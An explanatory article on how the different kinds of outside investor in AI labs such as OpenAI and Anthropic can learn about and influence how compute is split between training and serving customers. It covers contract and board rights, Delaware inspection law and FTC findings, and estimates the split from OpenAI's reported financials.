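# How outside investors in AI labs oversee compute spending and the pace of development

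## Who funds AI labs and what compute pays for

AI labs develop large AI models and sell the use of them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are standalone companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and Elon Musk's xAI are parts of larger ones. A lab's biggest cost is usually compute, the processing capacity it rents or owns to develop and run its models. Anthropic expects computing and infrastructure to remain its largest operating expense for the foreseeable future, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, an account of the company's prospectus (the disclosure document a company files before selling shares to the public).

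Customers don't always cover that cost. OpenAI lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*. Outside investors, meaning anyone who funds a lab without running it, make up the difference. They have an interest in how the lab's managers divide compute between developing new models and serving customers, and in how fast the managers push development. What investors can learn about those decisions, and whether they can change them, depends a good deal on what kind of investor they are.

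### The kinds of outside investor

A venture fund pools money from pension schemes, endowments and rich families to buy shares in companies not yet listed on a stock exchange. It expects most of its investments to disappoint and a few to earn enough to cover the rest, and it makes its money when it sells its shares, usually after a listing or a takeover. Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz all joined the round that OpenAI began to close in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. But the labs now need more money than venture funds can supply. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told Marketplace that OpenAI has also raised money from big technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds. Mutual funds mostly used to wait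 for a company to list before investing. Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, a firm that arranges investments in private companies, explained to Marketplace why they now invest earlier by saying he would rather buy into SpaceX at a valuation of $50 billion than at $1.75 trillion.

Sovereign funds invest a state's money for a return, and some also want to build an industry at home. CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* reported that MGX took part in OpenAI's November round. MGX is an Abu Dhabi technology investor whose founding partners are the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. About a week before the round, OpenAI had signed a multi-year agreement with G42 and the Emirati energy company ADNOC, under which OpenAI's models will support ADNOC's operations using computing infrastructure in the Emirates. Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon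 dolar oldu* describes both deals. They may be unrelated, but a state-backed investor might hope for agreements like the one with G42 and ADNOC as well as a higher share price.

Strategic investors also sell to the lab or buy from it, and most of them are cloud or chip companies. Some of a supplier's investment may come back to it as orders. At the price of Anthropic's public offering, Google's stake was worth more than $100 billion, as The Tech Portal reported. Anthropic expects to spend up to $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, according to its prospectus, as cited in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Google can therefore profit from Anthropic's growth as a shareholder and a supplier, but it can also lose business to Anthropic, because Google DeepMind competes for the same customers. OpenAI has similar backers. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to it and Nvidia,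 whose chips most labs use, committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

A lender wants its money back with interest and gets nothing extra if the lab becomes ten times more valuable, so it cares about whether the lab can still pay in five years and only indirectly about who has the best model. The example on record rests only on a press report. *Anthropic's S-1*, published in June 2026 by the share-trading platform Augment, mentions a chip lease of about $36 billion that was "in syndication", meaning that the arrangers were still spreading the financing among several lenders. In a typical chip lease, a separate company borrows to buy the chips and the lab pays rent for them. Convertible notes combine debt and equity, because the holder lends money and can later take shares instead of repayment. Anthropic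 has issued these too. According to Outlook India, a rise in the notes' value explains most of the company's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, though that rise did not cause any cash to leave the company.

Public shareholders buy shares on a stock exchange and can sell them on any trading day. Anthropic has had public shareholders since 19 November 2026. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for retail investors (private individuals). Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, so these shareholders profit only if the share price rises. They cannot outvote the co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes.

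### From first experiments to daily use

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A lab spends money on compute, first to find good values for these numbers and then to use them.

Developing a model starts with experiments. Researchers train many small models, most of which they discard, to compare designs and mixtures of data. They fit curves to the results to estimate how a much larger model would turn out. The lab then pretrains the large model in a long run on many chips at once. The model processes trillions of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts each next token, and after every batch of predictions a program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. After that, the lab usually applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, such as fixing a bug in a program. A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or another model, scores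 the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour those that scored well. Staff also test the model for skill and dangerous behaviour, and send it back for further work if they aren't satisfied with the results.

All of this uses development compute, which goes to research, experiments and training runs. Serving compute runs the finished model for customers. Every answer in ChatGPT uses some, and an agent that works on a customer's code for several hours uses a lot.

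A rule of thumb gives the rough proportions of arithmetic used for pretraining and for serving customers. Let *N* be the number of parameters active for each token and *D* the number of tokens in pretraining. Running the model takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Training takes about 6*N* per token, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the prediction itself. Pretraining therefore takes about 6*ND* operations and serving *T* tokens takes about 2*NT*, so the two are equal when *T* = 3*D*. For example, a model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens has used as much arithmetic for serving as for pretraining once it has processed 60 trillion tokens for customers, a volume that a popular model can reach.

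Investors can't use this formula to determine any lab's actual split of compute, because it leaves out experiments and reinforcement learning, which together may cost more than the publicized pretraining run. The number of operations is also a poor guide to chip-hours, because a chip serving customers spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

Serving compute is harder to separate from development compute because both include inference, the engineers' term for any running of a trained model. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to produce many attempts before anyone can grade them. A model also runs inference when it writes practice problems or worked solutions for its successor to learn from. The chips do the same work as they would for a paying customer, but this counts as development compute because the output is used to train the next model.

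Compute is harder to classify when a lab's staff use its own models. If an Anthropic researcher has Claude write the code for a training experiment, the company is running a finished model, but the use counts as development by purpose because the researcher is working on the next model. When someone in the legal department has the same model summarise a contract, the compute is ordinary office overhead and fits neither heading well. To separate the two uses, a lab would need to record who made each request and why.

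An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that out of every 100 chip-hours, a lab uses 45 to serve customers, 20 to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, 10 to write training data, 5 for researchers' own use of the models and 20 to adjust parameters. Its managers could truthfully tell an investor that 80% of compute goes to inference or that 55% goes to development, because the middle three uses count as both. Anyone comparing two labs on such figures first needs to know what each lab counted.

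Compute used to serve users doesn't always bring in money either. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI also has to run a model for the rest, who don't pay.

### Why investors care about the split

AI labs' revenue comes from serving models to customers. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. When chips are short, each chip used to train a new model is unavailable for serving. An investor who looked only at the next two quarters would want as much compute as possible used for serving.

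Customers leave for better models, which is a problem for that plan. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, down from 144% the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown mostly to people disliking several recent Claude releases while being impressed by OpenAI's newest one. He also mentions claims that summer is a weak season, so the cause isn't certain. If he is right about the models, the quarter's sales depended heavily on development work that each company had done months earlier.

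Development compute also matters because it helps determine how fast the models become more capable. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI do more and more of the research that produces the next AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to Outlook India, Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that such research could make its models advance faster than it can develop safety measures for them. The company's main commercial hope therefore depends on spending that also contributes to one of the main dangers, and an investor who asks the company to spend less is asking it to hold back on what it regards as the core of its business.

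Revenue from serving customers pays for next year's chips, which a lab can use for training. A lab that moves capacity from research to customers slows its research now but may well have a larger research budget later, so the move does not necessarily make development slower or safer in the long run.

### Who owns the leading labs

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The offer price was $83. Alongside the public sale, seven chip and technology companies bought a separate class of shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic (2026) published the final share count when the sale closed on 20 November. The amounts below are before bankers' fees, and the $2.0 billion is the share count multiplied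 by the price.

| What changed hands | Shares | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A shares, new money to Anthropic | 1,103,351,354 | $91.6 billion |
| Class A shares, from existing holders | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion |
| Class N shares, to the seven companies | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440,253,007 | $119.5 billion |

Many news reports give $107.3 billion for the total. They date from before the banks took up their option on another 147 million shares.

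At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares the company would have to issue if, for instance, employees used all their stock options. Reports use the two figures interchangeably. CoinGape's *Anthropic to Join Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* gives $1.5 trillion at the listing and $1.62 trillion in early December, an apparent rise of 8%. The share price had risen by about 46%, but the later valuation counts only existing shares.

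Anthropic's share price has swung widely since the listing. It opened at $111.50 on the first day (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), fell to about $73 within days, and closed at a record $126.00 on 4 December (*Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch*, 2026). On 21 December the company is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq companies. Funds that track the index will then buy the shares, and people who save through those funds will own a little of Anthropic even if they have no view on it. As of 4 December, Anthropic had not yet reported a quarter's results as a listed company (finanzen.at, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week*).

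xAI merged into Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX in February 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and SpaceX listed in June. Humain, a Saudi AI company that had put $3 billion into xAI, expected its stake to turn into SpaceX shares. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta's lab is a part of Meta; both parents have been on the stock market for years. Nobody can buy shares in these three labs alone. Their money comes through the parent, which can raise it on a scale that few independent labs could match: Alphabet announced plans in 2026 to sell $80 billion of shares to pay for AI infrastructure, $10 billion of it to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, according to the Miami Herald.

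OpenAI is still private and relies on private funding rounds. It has postponed its listing, which is now reportedly expected in 2027. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* reported that by mid-November it had raised about $15 billion more, half of what it had first sought, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI publishes no regular accounts. The press put its third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, and OpenAI has not officially confirmed the revenue figure. OpenAI said the March money was for research, products and computing infrastructure, but did not say how much would go to each.

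## What investors ask to see, and what entitles them to it

OpenAI's larger investors may know more than the public about how the company divides its spending between developing models and serving them. Their rights to information depend on their contracts, US securities rules and the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

### Questions about compute

Investors ask most of their questions about compute to find out whether it will pay for itself. They want to know what share of a lab's compute serves paying customers, because revenue from those customers, or new investment, has to cover the rest. They ask what the next training run will cost for the same reason. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that the cost would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His remark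 appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. Such forecasts help an investor gauge the industry, but the investor needs a lab's own budget to see what that lab plans to spend next year.

Investors also ask for the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue (the direct costs of delivering what customers use). A lab that takes in $100 and spends $60 on serving customers has a gross margin of 40%, and the remaining $40 has to pay for research, salaries and everything else. If serving those customers cost $110, more sales on the same terms would increase the lab's losses.

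Labs book chips years ahead, so investors can also ask how much of the time the chips are in use. If a lab pays a fixed rent and uses the chips 60% of the time, each chip-hour it uses costs two thirds more than it would at full use. The cloud company is often in a safer position than the lab. One cloud company wrote in an internal document reviewed by FTC staff that if its partner lab ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself.

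If the lab delays a release, revenue from the new model comes later, but the lab still has to pay rent on the chips. An investor would want to know how many months of delay the lab can afford and why it is waiting. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new Mythos model to selected partners for safety reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that some observers doubted whether Anthropic had enough compute to offer such a large model widely. Both explanations could be true, but outsiders couldn't check whether compute was short without Anthropic's capacity figures.

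### PitchBook's list for Anthropic

*Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the financial data company PitchBook, described five gaps in what the public knew about Anthropic. Rolfes published it on 9 June, when private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and its draft prospectus was still confidential.

Gross margin came first. Rolfes reported that Anthropic had spent 71 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and expected to spend 56 cents in the second. He subtracted these from a dollar to get gross margins of about 29% and 44%. This gives the gross margin only if all of that compute served customers. Training normally counts as research spending, so if the 71 cents included any training, the true margin was higher than he calculated. Other direct costs, such as customer support, would lower it. In Rolfes's model, a gross margin below 35% made Anthropic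 worth $180 billion to $290 billion, and one between 40% and 50% made it worth $550 billion to $875 billion in his base case.

Rolfes also wanted to know who the revenue came from. He estimated that, after the cost of serving customers, Anthropic might keep only 15% to 25% of what its heaviest business users paid, but more than 60% of what light consumer subscribers paid. Google and Amazon complicated this because they were large shareholders as well as large sources of revenue. He thought business involving them could make up 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue.

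The third gap was profit after deducting staff pay in shares. Anthropic's projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter left out that pay, which Rolfes guessed came to between $500 million and $1.5 billion a quarter. He also didn't know who would control the company after the listing. Finally, he asked for the total compute bill across all suppliers and a plan for the years after 2029. The supplier he knew most about was SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and had disclosed the terms in its own prospectus.

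The cover of Anthropic's October prospectus states who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. The co-founders hold a majority of the votes, which decides most other matters. Investors got both the clean public-benefit status that Rolfes had said in June would make him keener on the shares and the founder control through special shares that he had said would make him less keen.

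The other gaps closed to different degrees. A US prospectus has to include audited accounts, so investors could now start from Anthropic's reported costs. They could also see the first-half net loss, which the convertible notes had increased. Anthropic also disclosed how much it expects to spend on compute from Google through 2033, which is part of the plan Rolfes had asked for.

Rolfes never asked directly for the split between development and serving. But an investor who knew the total compute bill and how much of it was included in the cost of revenue could estimate the split fairly well by subtraction.

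### Seats on the board

A board seat is the strongest entitlement an investor can have. Directors approve budgets, and Delaware law lets them inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their job. A director who asks how much compute goes to training should get an answer, and can press managers to calculate the figure if nobody has. Investors who lead a funding round often get to choose a director. Many also require that the board, including their own nominee, approve the company's annual budget, according to Morrison Foerster's *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*.

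A director owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, which limits what a director can do for the investor who nominated them. This is especially awkward when the investor also competes with the lab. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, and left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

An observer attends board meetings but can't vote. The National Venture Capital Association, the American trade body for venture funds, sets out the usual terms in its template *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025). Under it, the observer receives the same notices, minutes and papers as the directors. The company can withhold papers or send the observer out of the room to protect trade secrets or highly confidential information, or to avoid competitive harm. A plan for dividing compute between the next model and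 current customers would easily fit these exceptions. An observer therefore learns the split only if the managers put it before the board and choose not to use the exceptions.

Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat amid antitrust scrutiny. FTC staff noted that, according to a company spokesperson, Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI.

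Sovereign funds also face US government screening of foreign investments for national security risks. A right to send an observer can trigger a review even if the fund has no control over the company. For this reason, foreign investors often sign a side letter giving up the observer seat, according to the drafters' notes in the NVCA template. An optional clause also bars them from non-public technical information, although they can still receive financial results. It isn't clear whether a table of chip-hours would count as technical information or financial results.

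### What the standard contract provides

Most venture investors have neither kind of seat and rely on their information rights, meaning their contractual right to see accounts, budgets and records. Only "Major Investors", who hold more than an agreed number of shares, get the full set. The NVCA template requires the company to send them:

- annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, which the parties can agree must be audited
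- unaudited quarterly accounts within 45 days, and monthly ones within 30 days if the parties agree
- the annual budget and business plan that the board has approved, with monthly forecasts of income and cash flow

None of these has to show training and serving separately. A budget might separate them if the lab's managers plan that way, and a Major Investor would then see the split without having to ask.

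The template also gives Major Investors a right of inspection. They can visit the company, examine its books and discuss its finances with its officers. The company doesn't have to create new information for them or reveal anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. If a fund asks a lab what share of last quarter's chip-hours went to training, for example, the lab doesn't have to calculate the figure, and if it already has one, it can probably withhold it as confidential.

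This is only a template, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with their investors are mostly private. An investor putting in a very large sum can ask for more. Morrison Foerster describe a catch-all clause that requires the company to send whatever financial or business information the investor requests, which could include the split.

### Rights that come from the law

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets shareholders inspect company records for a purpose reasonably related to their interests as shareholders. Shareholders often use it to look for evidence before they sue. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) explains that courts used to limit them mostly to formal documents such as board minutes, but over time also allowed emails and text messages, some many years old. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) says that some shareholders were by then seeking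 the kind of documents that companies normally hand over only in a full lawsuit.

Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection right under section 220 on 25 March 2025 by defining the records it covers. These include board minutes, papers given to directors, the last three years' annual accounts and certain agreements with shareholders. A shareholder must act in good faith, describe the purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity", and ask only for records that specifically relate to that purpose, according to JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*. To get other records, the shareholder generally has to show the Delaware Court of Chancery a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. The new rules apply retroactively, except to demands made and cases filed on or before 17 February 2025 (Mayer Brown,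 2025). *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) still describes section 220 as a viable tool, based on cases since the change.

Whether a shareholder can use section 220 to see how Anthropic divides compute between training and customers depends on what the directors saw. If managers showed them a slide with that split, a shareholder with a proper purpose could in principle get it, perhaps with a duty to keep it confidential. If the managers settled the matter by email among themselves, the shareholder's chances are poor. A shareholder who simply wants AI development to slow down probably wouldn't meet the purpose requirement, while one with some evidence of mismanagement might.

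Many venture investors can't use section 220 while a lab is private, because the NVCA template includes a waiver of it that lasts until the company lists. Their contractual right to accounts, budgets and inspections ends just before the listing. If Anthropic's early backers signed these standard terms, in November 2026 they lost the right to see the budget in advance and regained the right to request board minutes.

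Listed companies also have to follow federal securities rules, which give every shareholder the same published information. A company must publish quarterly accounts and audited annual accounts, describe its material risks (those a reasonable investor would care about) and discuss known trends that are likely to affect its results. Regulators and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. These rules are easier to enforce than a venture contract, but they don't require a lab to publish how it divides its compute. If moving chips from serving customers to training were likely to cut Anthropic's revenue materially, it would probably have to disclose something, but it could do so in a paragraph about limited capacity, without reporting chip-hours.

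### What cloud companies can see

Strategic investors have sources of information that other shareholders lack. The best public evidence is the FTC staff study of January 2025, which covered three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. In January 2024, the agency used its power to demand documents from companies without accusing them of anything, and sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It collected their answers until September.

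At least one cloud company had access to its partner's customer counts and followed its weekly revenue. At least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. A cloud company compared its partnership to a crystal ball that showed several years of future demand for AI infrastructure, which is useful to a firm deciding where to build data centres. Some contracts also gave the cloud company access to the lab's models and development methods, and at least one provided for engineers to work inside the other company.

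The staff also looked at the cloud companies' influence over the labs. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one barred the lab from offering a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. The staff found that the cloud companies had used their consultation rights to varying degrees, but didn't report that any of them had set a lab's training budget.

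The published version blacks out many passages and mostly withholds the names, so readers can't tell which lab agreed to what. The contracts may also have changed since 2024. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain because it dates from the Biden administration and the Trump administration now runs the agency.

A cloud company that invests in a lab can probably tell more about how the lab divides its computing between development and customer use than any other outside investor without a board seat. It bills the lab for the chips and can learn from how the lab uses them. A training run that keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks looks different from customer traffic, which rises in the morning and falls at night, though reinforcement learning and generating training data are harder to classify. But each supplier sees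 only its own machines. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips and also rents from SpaceX, so Google could notice a big training run in its own data centres and know little about what was running in Amazon's or SpaceX's.

### What labs volunteer

Labs share compute figures with investors when they want to raise money. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030 and to have revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*, which relied on CNBC's unnamed sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier spoken of $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments, and some people worried that the company's plans had outgrown its likely revenue. The $600 billion and $1.4 trillion figures may cover different periods, so it isn't clear how much of the difference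 was a real cut.

The $600 billion is a total for all compute, so an investor couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI was planning for many more customers or for much larger training runs. The two plans carry different risks. A lab can wait for demand before adding capacity for customers, but it has to pay for a training run before anyone knows how good the model will be.

Figures like these also need definitions. The same sources said OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $8 billion. The $8 billion was probably cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeded cash coming in. Total spending of $8 billion would have left OpenAI with a profit, and it lost $39 billion that year.

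In April 2026 OpenAI argued in a memo to investors that it had added compute faster and more consistently than Anthropic, giving it a critical edge. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described the memo as probably a response to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Around the same time, OpenAI paused a large data centre project in Britain because of regulation and energy costs. OpenAI may well have been right about compute, since it had kept up with rising demand. But it chose what to compare and when, whereas an investor with contractual rights could have asked for the same figures every quarter, whether or not they were favourable.

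### Why labs hold back detail

Small investors see the least, partly because every extra recipient means more work for the company and another possible leak. Under the NVCA template, a shareholder below the Major Investor threshold can ask at most once a quarter for a statement of how many shares exist, and gets no accounts. Once a company goes public, small shareholders get the same information as venture funds, because the company then has to limit what it tells investors to what it files publicly. But Google can still receive confidential information as a supplier.

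Labs also have good reasons to be careful about what they share with large investors. A lab's training budget gives a rival some idea of how big the lab's next model will be and when it might arrive. A chip supplier that knows a lab is short of capacity can charge it more. One company in the FTC study wrote about the risk that cloud companies would clone their partners' research.

Security is another reason, since knowing which data centre holds a model would be useful to anyone trying to steal it. Information can also leak through an investor who means the lab no harm. The NVCA template has an optional definition for investors, potentially including public pension funds, that a freedom-of-information law could force to disclose what a company tells them.

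These worries are much weaker for old or rounded figures. If a lab announced that roughly 60% of last year's compute had gone to development, a thief would learn nothing about where its models are, and a rival would learn fairly little about its next model.

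## Working out how much compute goes to training and how much to serving users

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how they divide their compute between training and serving users, so an investor with no right to see their budgets has to estimate the division from their financial accounts. This gives a share of spending rather than a share of chips, and it can be far off because accountants and engineers classify the same work differently.

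### How to estimate the split

A lab's income statement usually has four headings for operating costs, and compute can appear under any of them. Cost of revenue is mostly the chips that run models for paying customers, plus items such as customer support and card fees. Research and development (R&D) covers experiments, training runs and researchers' pay. The other two are sales and marketing, and general and administrative costs.

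If the lab gives its total compute expense, an investor can take the cost of revenue, subtract whatever in it isn't compute, add the compute that free users consumed if the lab records that somewhere else, and divide by the total:

serving share = (*C* − *n* + *F*) ÷ *K*

Here *C* is the cost of revenue, *n* is the part of it that isn't compute, *F* is the compute for free users that *C* leaves out, and *K* is the total compute expense. What remains of *K* after subtracting the compute used to serve users went to development and to the lab's own use of its models. Labs rarely disclose *n* or *F*. A private lab may not disclose *K* either, in which case the investor has to estimate it from cost lines that include many other expenses.

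Staff pay is a large non-compute cost within R&D spending, which includes researchers' salaries and shares. The blogger Ed Zitron reports in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* that OpenAI's share-based pay for all staff came to $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. Treating the whole R&D line as compute therefore overstates how much compute goes to development.

Free users push the estimate the other way if the lab records their compute as marketing. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* describes projections Anthropic made in 2025, which give an idea of the size of this effect. Anthropic put its gross margin for 2024 at minus 94% counting only paying users and minus 109% counting all users. For 2025 it expected 50% and 47%. The gap is small because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. OpenAI has far more free users, so how it records their compute could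 change the estimate a lot.

At least one lab, Anthropic, also counts most of its internal use of its own models as R&D, even though some of that use is ordinary office work.

Some payments to cloud companies don't buy any compute. Zitron explains in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* that Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue under a long-standing agreement. If OpenAI includes that share in its cost of revenue, serving looks more expensive than it is. Anthropic counts cloud resellers' cut as a sales and marketing expense, so the two labs' cost of revenue may not be comparable.

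Shared clusters are harder to account for, because the accountants have to decide how to divide the cost between research and serving customers. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million a month. Customers use 70% of the chips during the busy half of the day and 30% during the quiet half, and researchers use the rest. Over the month customers use half of the chip-hours, so the accountants could charge $50 million to cost of revenue. Or they could argue that the lab has to keep 70% of the chips ready for customers' busiest hours, and charge $70 million for the same usage.

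### OpenAI in 2025

OpenAI hasn't filed public accounts, so the best figures come from audited statements that Zitron published in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Financial Times independently verified the documents. That makes them much better evidence than an anonymous tip, but outsiders have only the lines Zitron chose to publish and none of the notes that explain what each line includes. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, wrote that it was hard to know what to think of the figures.

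The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Of which to Microsoft, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | |

The simplest estimate counts the whole cost of revenue as serving and all of R&D as development. Serving's share is then 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 19.18), or 28%. The same calculation gives 25% for 2024. This estimate is probably too low, because the R&D figure includes researchers' pay, which isn't spending on compute.

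Another common approach is to count only the R&D money that went to Microsoft, on the theory that Microsoft sells OpenAI compute and doesn't employ its researchers. That puts the share spent on serving users at 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 10.59), or 41%. But this calculation includes what OpenAI paid every supplier to serve customers and only what it paid one supplier for research. The $8.59 billion of R&D that went elsewhere must include a lot of staff pay, but it also includes any training OpenAI did on chips rented from other companies. If it did much training that way, 41% is too high.

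Counting only payments to Microsoft in both lines puts serving's share at 36%. This compares spending with the same company, but it covers more of one line than the other. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of the cost of revenue and 55% of R&D. If OpenAI used Microsoft for most of its customer work and rented training chips elsewhere, serving's share of the total was lower than 36%.

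Microsoft's cut of revenue could lower the share that goes to serving further. A fifth of $13.07 billion is $2.6 billion, far more than the $527 million that Microsoft received under sales and marketing. If OpenAI paid the full 20% and recorded it as a cost, nearly all of it must be in the cost of revenue. Subtracting $2.6 billion from Microsoft's $6.05 billion leaves $3.4 billion for serving, which lowers the share to 24%. OpenAI may instead subtract the cut before it reports revenue, in which case the $6.05 billion needs no adjustment.

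OpenAI's sales and marketing costs grew fivefold in 2025. The cost of running ChatGPT for free users might help explain the increase, but it is unclear from Zitron's report whether that cost was included. Microsoft received very little of the sales and marketing spending, so if it did include compute for free users, most of that compute ran on chips that weren't Microsoft's.

Based on the published line items, serving's share of compute could be anywhere from about a quarter to about two fifths, and free users could raise it further. An investor can be fairly confident that OpenAI recorded more compute as development than as serving in 2025. This evidence would barely support a claim that serving's share rose by five percentage points in a year.

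### Epoch AI's estimate and the Azure leak

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimated OpenAI's 2024 split from reports in The Information and The New York Times, whose journalists had seen documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. The reported amounts were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for "research compute amortized over multiple years". Because the last amount was only one year's share of a larger bill, Epoch assumed the bill was spread over two years and counted $2 billion. That makes $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for inference, so by this estimate serving users accounted for about 26% of the total.

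Epoch acknowledged the weaknesses. The documents included a forecast for the last quarter of 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. As a check, Epoch noted that spending $1.8 billion on inference against $3.7 billion of revenue implies a margin of about 50%, which is plausible.

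OpenAI's audited statements now provide another check on Epoch's estimates for 2024. Epoch's estimate of R&D compute spending is 64% of audited R&D costs, and its estimate of inference spending is 68% of the audited cost of revenue. Both leave reasonable room for staff and other costs. If the same proportions held in 2025, OpenAI spent about $12.3 billion on R&D compute and $5.1 billion on serving users, so serving made up 29% of the combined total. The proportions may well have changed, so these 2025 figures are only rough estimates.

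Epoch also estimated how much of the R&D compute went into the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high values gives about $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into chip time. Its high estimate for GPT-4o is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost around $70 million at $2 per chip-hour if each chip ran at 40% of its rated speed.

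Even with the high value for every model and $3 per chip-hour, the final runs add up to about $1.7 billion, a third of the $5 billion. The real amount was probably well below that, since it's unlikely that every input is at the top of its range. Most of the development compute therefore went to experiments and to models that OpenAI hadn't released. An investor who hears that a lab has postponed its next big training run shouldn't assume that its development compute has fallen by much.

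According to leaked documents that Zitron saw, OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2024, twice Epoch's figure, and another $8.67 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Quarterly spending rose from $547 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $3.65 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

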